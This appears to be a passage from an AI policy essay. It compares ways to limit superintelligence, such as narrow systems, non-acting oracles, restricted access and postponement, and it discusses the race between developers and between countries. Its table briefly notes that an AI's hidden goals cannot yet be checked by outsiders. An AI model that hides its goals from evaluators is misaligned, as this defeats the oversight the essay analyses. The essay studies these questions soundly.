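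Outside evaluators could be enough in the second case, since they would give each developer a reason to trust the others. Trust gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If one defector can spoil the agreement and each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all wait is 59% with five rivals and 48% with seven.

Altman's statements suggest he sees the second case. After the break-ins, he said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden". Governments seem closer to the first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, using much the same words about winning that he later used when signing the accord. He also reports that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei gave the Chinese some reason to think so, since he insists that a slowdown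 must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China.

A similar suspicion exists within the United States. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A rule that slows everyone equally would keep Anthropic in front. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it doesn't justify leaving the race unregulated.

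### Which limit to choose

The table applies the four questions to each target.

| Target | Still superintelligence? | Exploitable output? | Survives competition? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excels in one field | No | Yes, within the field | Probably, within the field | Partly; a missing skill is hard to prove |
| Specialists taught from an empty program | The program as a learner, yes; each specialist, no | Yes, especially in combination | Possibly | Teaching records, yes; customers' combinations, no |
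| Explains and predicts but doesn't act | Yes | Yes | Doubtful where speed matters | Its connections, yes; hidden goals, not yet |
| Fast agents slightly better than people | Not individually | Yes | Until rivals build something better | Partly; the number of copies matters |
| Restricted access | Yes | Yes, by insiders and thieves | Yes | Only with access to the developer |
| Postponement | No, until it ends | Only that of existing systems | Only if rivals wait | Yes, where evaluators have access |

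Someone who mainly fears accidents should probably give up autonomy in the system first, whereas someone who fears criminals should restrict access. Neither helps much against a government that misuses its own system, because the government can order its engineers to install whatever it likes. Postponement helps against such misuse, but only while it lasts.

Limits also differ in how easy they are to lift. A minister can change a setting to turn a system that proposes repairs into one that installs them. Lifting a limit would be harder if the minister also needed a court, an outside evaluator or another country to agree.
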